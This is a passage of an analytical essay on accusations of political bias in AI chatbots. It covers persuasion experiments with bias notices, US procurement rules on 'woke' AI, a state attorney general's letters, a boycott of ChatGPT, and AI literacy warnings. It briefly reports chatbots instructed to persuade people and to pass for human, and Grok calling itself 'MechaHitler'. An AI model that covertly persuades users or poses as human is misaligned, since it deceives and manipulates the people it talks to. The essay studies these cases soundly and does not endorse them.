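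The experiment is weaker evidence that such claims work outside a survey. Respondents read the notice immediately before the conversation, and it came from researchers with no obvious stake. A real accusation often comes from a politician whom half the audience distrusts, and people may have forgotten it by the time they next use a chatbot. The failure of the general notice also suggests that mentioning bias may not be enough. That notice added that companies try to reduce bias, and it gave respondents no opponent to resist.

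### When discounting a source is reasonable

People should give less weight to a source they believe is biased, so a drop in persuasion doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. A Republican who believes ChatGPT leans left has a good reason to be wary when it says tax cuts don't pay for themselves.

But the same belief should have the opposite effect on some of the other topics. ChatGPT argued against rent control, which is the usual conservative position and the opposite of what one would expect from a left-wing bias. A Republican who supports rent control should therefore have found the argument more credible after reading the notice. DiGiuseppe and Robison still found an effect when they accounted for whether a misconception fitted the respondent's party, which suggests that some people discounted the source without considering which side its bias would favor. The test is imperfect, though,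 because they classed Republicans who think trade deficits are harmful as out of step with their party, although Trump has called trade deficits harmful for years.

The notices did not mention that the researchers had told ChatGPT to make its arguments, tone and style as persuasive as possible, and even to try to pass for a human. Respondents did know they were talking to ChatGPT, and those who resisted were right to think it was trying to influence them, but the notices had given them a different reason to distrust it.

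Whether blanket scepticism harms people depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose that a conversation moves a person a distance *m* towards whatever the chatbot argues, and that it argues for the correct side in a share *q* of conversations. The average movement towards the truth is:

qm − (1 − q)m = (2q − 1)m

If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the average is 0.8*m*, and a notice that cuts all persuasion by 28% reduces it to about 0.58*m*. If the chatbot is right only 30% of the time, the average is −0.4*m*, and the same notice improves it to about −0.29*m*. The notice therefore leaves people worse informed whenever the chatbot is right more than half the time, assuming its good and bad arguments are equally persuasive and important. A person who could tell good arguments from bad ones would do better in both cases.

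The experiment used the economists' consensus as its standard of truth, so the chatbot was right by design. That standard is more convincing for some topics than for others. Good evidence shows that rent control tends to reduce the supply of rental housing. But one of the economists' statements was that government deficits are "not necessarily a problem", and someone could accept that and still think a government in difficulty should spend less. The researchers also left ChatGPT to identify the consensus. Some respondents who kept their view may therefore have lost very little accuracy.

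Accusing the chatbot of bias made it less convincing, but most of its persuasive effect remained. Even after the longer notice, people's views moved by 0.86 of a point, and more than a fifth of people reversed their position.

### The charge of "woke" AI

Republican politicians make the most prominent accusation of bias, that chatbots are "woke", meaning socially progressive. In July 2025 Trump signed an order limiting which language models federal agencies may buy. He said at the time that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protecting Americans from biased AI, although it applies only to what the government buys.

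The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) says that models must be truthful and must be neutral tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). As evidence, it cites one model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and a third that said a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

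Real evidence supports this accusation, but the order doesn't cite the strongest evidence. It relies on three anecdotes, which can't establish a general slant, although Google did admit the fault in Gemini's pictures. Surveys in which both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-wing slant are much stronger evidence. None of this supports the order's claim that DEI "poses an existential threat to reliable AI", or explains why a rule about neutrality names only one side's dogmas. Andrew Hall notes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not said how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship.

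*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the head of the White House budget office, gave agencies practical instructions for writing the rules into contracts. It left the phrase "such as DEI" out of the neutrality principle. Sellers must provide documents such as a summary of the model's training and known risks, and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and bias test results, and can end a contract if a seller refuses to fix a violation. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

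The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, went further in October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that its new contract clause mostly drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and the phrase "unbiased AI principles", which several commenters had opposed. The clause instead calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend their use at any time. An earlier draft had allowed suspension only until the seller fixed the problem. The Pentagon kept the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon sent its buyers a memo that month telling them the White House rules were mandatory and giving them contract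 templates.

These rules could produce better evidence about bias, because access to system prompts would help an agency detect a change like the one that made Grok talk about South Africa. But the rules also give officials power over companies without requiring proof of bias. A company that can lose a contract over "other factors determined by the Government" has a reason to avoid even accurate answers that annoy the government.

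### Six prompts and four legal demands

Missouri's attorney general pursued chatbot companies in July 2025 on much weaker evidence. Bailey (2025) wrote to Microsoft about a test in which the Media Research Center, a conservative advocacy group, had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. He said that three of them, including Microsoft's Copilot, had put Trump last and that one had refused to answer. He demanded documents about how Microsoft designed its chatbot and suggested that the company might be breaking a consumer protection law. He sent similar letters to Google, OpenAI and Meta.

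The accusation against Microsoft may have been false. *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, a press release from the Missouri Attorney General's Office, names ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as the chatbots that ranked Trump last. If those were the only three, Microsoft's Copilot did not rank him last. The office also accuses Gemini of "barely concealed radical rhetoric" about America's founding, but Reason points out that it gave no examples.

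Even if all four chatbots had ranked Trump last, that wouldn't show bias, because answering the question requires deciding how to weigh his support for Israel against anything he has said about Jews, and facts alone can't settle that. The consumer protection argument would be stronger if a company had advertised its chatbot as neutral and then secretly slanted it. The letter to Microsoft accuses the company of misleading consumers but quotes no advertisement.

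Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, reports two legal scholars' objections. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago argued that an attorney general can't threaten an investigation to change what a chatbot says about a president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford said that officials who send such letters often don't need to win in court, because they can use embarrassing internal messages to shame a company into changing its policies, and many companies would rather appease them than fight. Platformer also noted that Bailey had not written to xAI, although Grok had recently been calling itself "MechaHitler", so antisemitism was probably not his main concern.

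The advocacy group gained too, because a question that took minutes to ask led to four official demands. Its article about the users interviewed by CNTI also mixes good and bad evidence. The Media Research Center reported that on four consecutive days in December 2025, ChatGPT denied that the conservative activist Charlie Kirk had been assassinated three months earlier. That is a serious error, but a model that relied on older training text would make it regardless of the victim's politics. The article ends by asking readers to contact their representatives and demand action against the technology companies.

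### Accusations from the left

Democrats and other critics of Trump have accused AI companies of moving closer to the administration. Brookings lists some of their reasons, such as Apple's chief executive giving Trump a plaque on a 24-karat gold base. Such gestures are good evidence that companies want to please the president, but little evidence of how their chatbots answer questions. In Brookings' quizzes, only Grok's answers had changed much.

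The QuitGPT campaign mostly avoids this mistake because it doesn't depend on claims about slanted answers. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to public records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting Trump. People who don't want their subscriptions to help fund such donations have a good reason to cancel, however balanced ChatGPT's answers are. But they would be wrong to conclude from the donations that ChatGPT gives right-wing answers.

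The campaign urged people to switch to other chatbots, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*, so rival companies stood to gain. The campaign's best opportunity came at the end of February 2026, when Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Trump had just called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours, with limits similar to those Anthropic had wanted. Trump's label therefore doesn't explain the dispute well. It doesn't describe the companies' products well either, since the Washington Post's test that June found that OpenAI's model gave more one-sided left-leaning answers than Anthropic's.

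Users reacted quickly. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that the number of people in the United States who deleted the ChatGPT app was 295% higher on 28 February than the day before. That is about four times as many, but the total may still have been small if few people delete the app on a normal day. QuitGPT said that more than 2.5 million people had taken part in the boycott, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, but this total includes people who only shared news of it. Even if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have been less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

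Claude's rise to the top of the app rankings shows that a rival can gain when people turn against a company, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic started the campaign or that the complaints were unfair.

### Chatbots sold as the alternative

Companies can also profit from distrust by selling a chatbot as a correction for other chatbots' bias. Musk has blamed left-wing bias in AI on "woke" training data and promised to make Grok "politically neutral", though American raters thought it leaned left. In July 2025, when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. Brookings reports that the version released the next day named low birth rates instead. When an owner changes an answer because he disagrees with it, users have reason to doubt the promise of neutrality, whichever answer they prefer.

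Two conservative social media companies, Gab and Truth Social, offer chatbots meant to counter liberal bias. In Brookings' tests, Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost every quiz question and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. Brookings asked each question three times, and Arya's answers varied on 42.5% of them. Truth Social's Truth Search cited only a few outlets, all conservative-leaning, yet its quiz answers placed it on the left. Some of the articles it cited had little to do with the question, such as one about the Chinese Communist Party when Brookings asked about public broadcasting.

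A customer who left ChatGPT because of its slant could therefore end up with a chatbot that slants more strongly the other way, or one that gives much the same answers with more agreeable links. These were small tests of products that may have changed since, but they show why evidence of bias in one chatbot isn't evidence that a competitor is less biased.

### The liar's dividend and the cost of warnings

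Politicians can also exploit a general distrust of evidence. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described the "liar's dividend", the benefit liars get when people know convincing fakes exist. A politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a fake, and this excuse becomes more plausible as the public hears more about fakes.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from calling a true story misinformation. In five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, they described real scandals and invented the politicians' responses. Politicians who called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. This claim worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and it did not lower general trust in the media.

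A claim of chatbot bias can work the same way. Suppose a chatbot correctly lists a senator's votes on health care. The senator can reply that everyone knows chatbots are biased, without disputing a single vote. Chatbots may in fact be biased in general, which makes the excuse more useful. A chatbot's answer is also text, the kind of evidence for which the excuse worked best. But no study cited here has tested whether politicians can use claims of chatbot bias this way, and anyone can check the votes against the official record.

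Well-meant warnings can cause a similar problem. In 2020, Katherine Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues reported the same pattern for fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. But Andrew Guess and colleagues found in 2020 that tips for spotting false news reduced Americans' belief in false headlines more than in mainstream ones.

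There is less evidence about warnings for chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or another political issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a warning that chatbots can have motives other than providing accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference beyond the general warning.

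Unlike the notices about ChatGPT's training data, this warning gave the right reason for caution, but it also had no significant effect on trust in AI. Trust fell by an estimated 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the interval ruled out a fall of more than about 2.4. The general notice that failed in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment may have been too reassuring, because it described chatbots as designed to give balanced answers. The labels about flattery did not clearly reduce a chatbot's influence either.

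Orchinik and Rand interpret the small change in trust as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted, though people can keep their general trust in AI and still discount a particular conversation in which the chatbot is right. The experiments mostly used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they couldn't show whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether the warning also weakens useful persuasion, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories. If the warning halved useful persuasion too, then by the formula above it would do more harm than good for a chatbot that was usually right.

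### Claims of neutrality

Critics of a chatbot company can exploit users' distrust, but the company can exploit their trust just as easily. Users prefer answers without a slant, so the company has an incentive to call its chatbot neutral whether or not it is. A user who checks that claim only briefly may come to trust the chatbot more without good reason.

Official approval could make such a claim more persuasive. The White House memo lets agencies rely on sellers' own bias tests, and Hickok (2026) criticises it for allowing companies to evaluate themselves. A company could then tell the public that its model meets the government's "Unbiased AI Principles", even if the main evidence was a test the company had designed and scored. Vought's suggestion of testing pairs of prompts on political topics is sensible, but a company that chooses the pairs can leave out the ones its model fails. The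 General Services Administration's right to run its own tests is a better safeguard, although the public would benefit only if the agency published the questions and results.

There is little direct evidence that promises of neutrality make a chatbot more persuasive. The closest test is the general notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, which said that companies design these systems to give balanced responses. People read it just before a conversation in which ChatGPT had instructions to argue for one side, and they were no more persuaded than those who had read nothing. The notice also mentioned remaining bias, which may have cancelled out the reassurance. Or people may have already assumed that ChatGPT was neutral, in which case a company could benefit from that assumption without promising neutrality.
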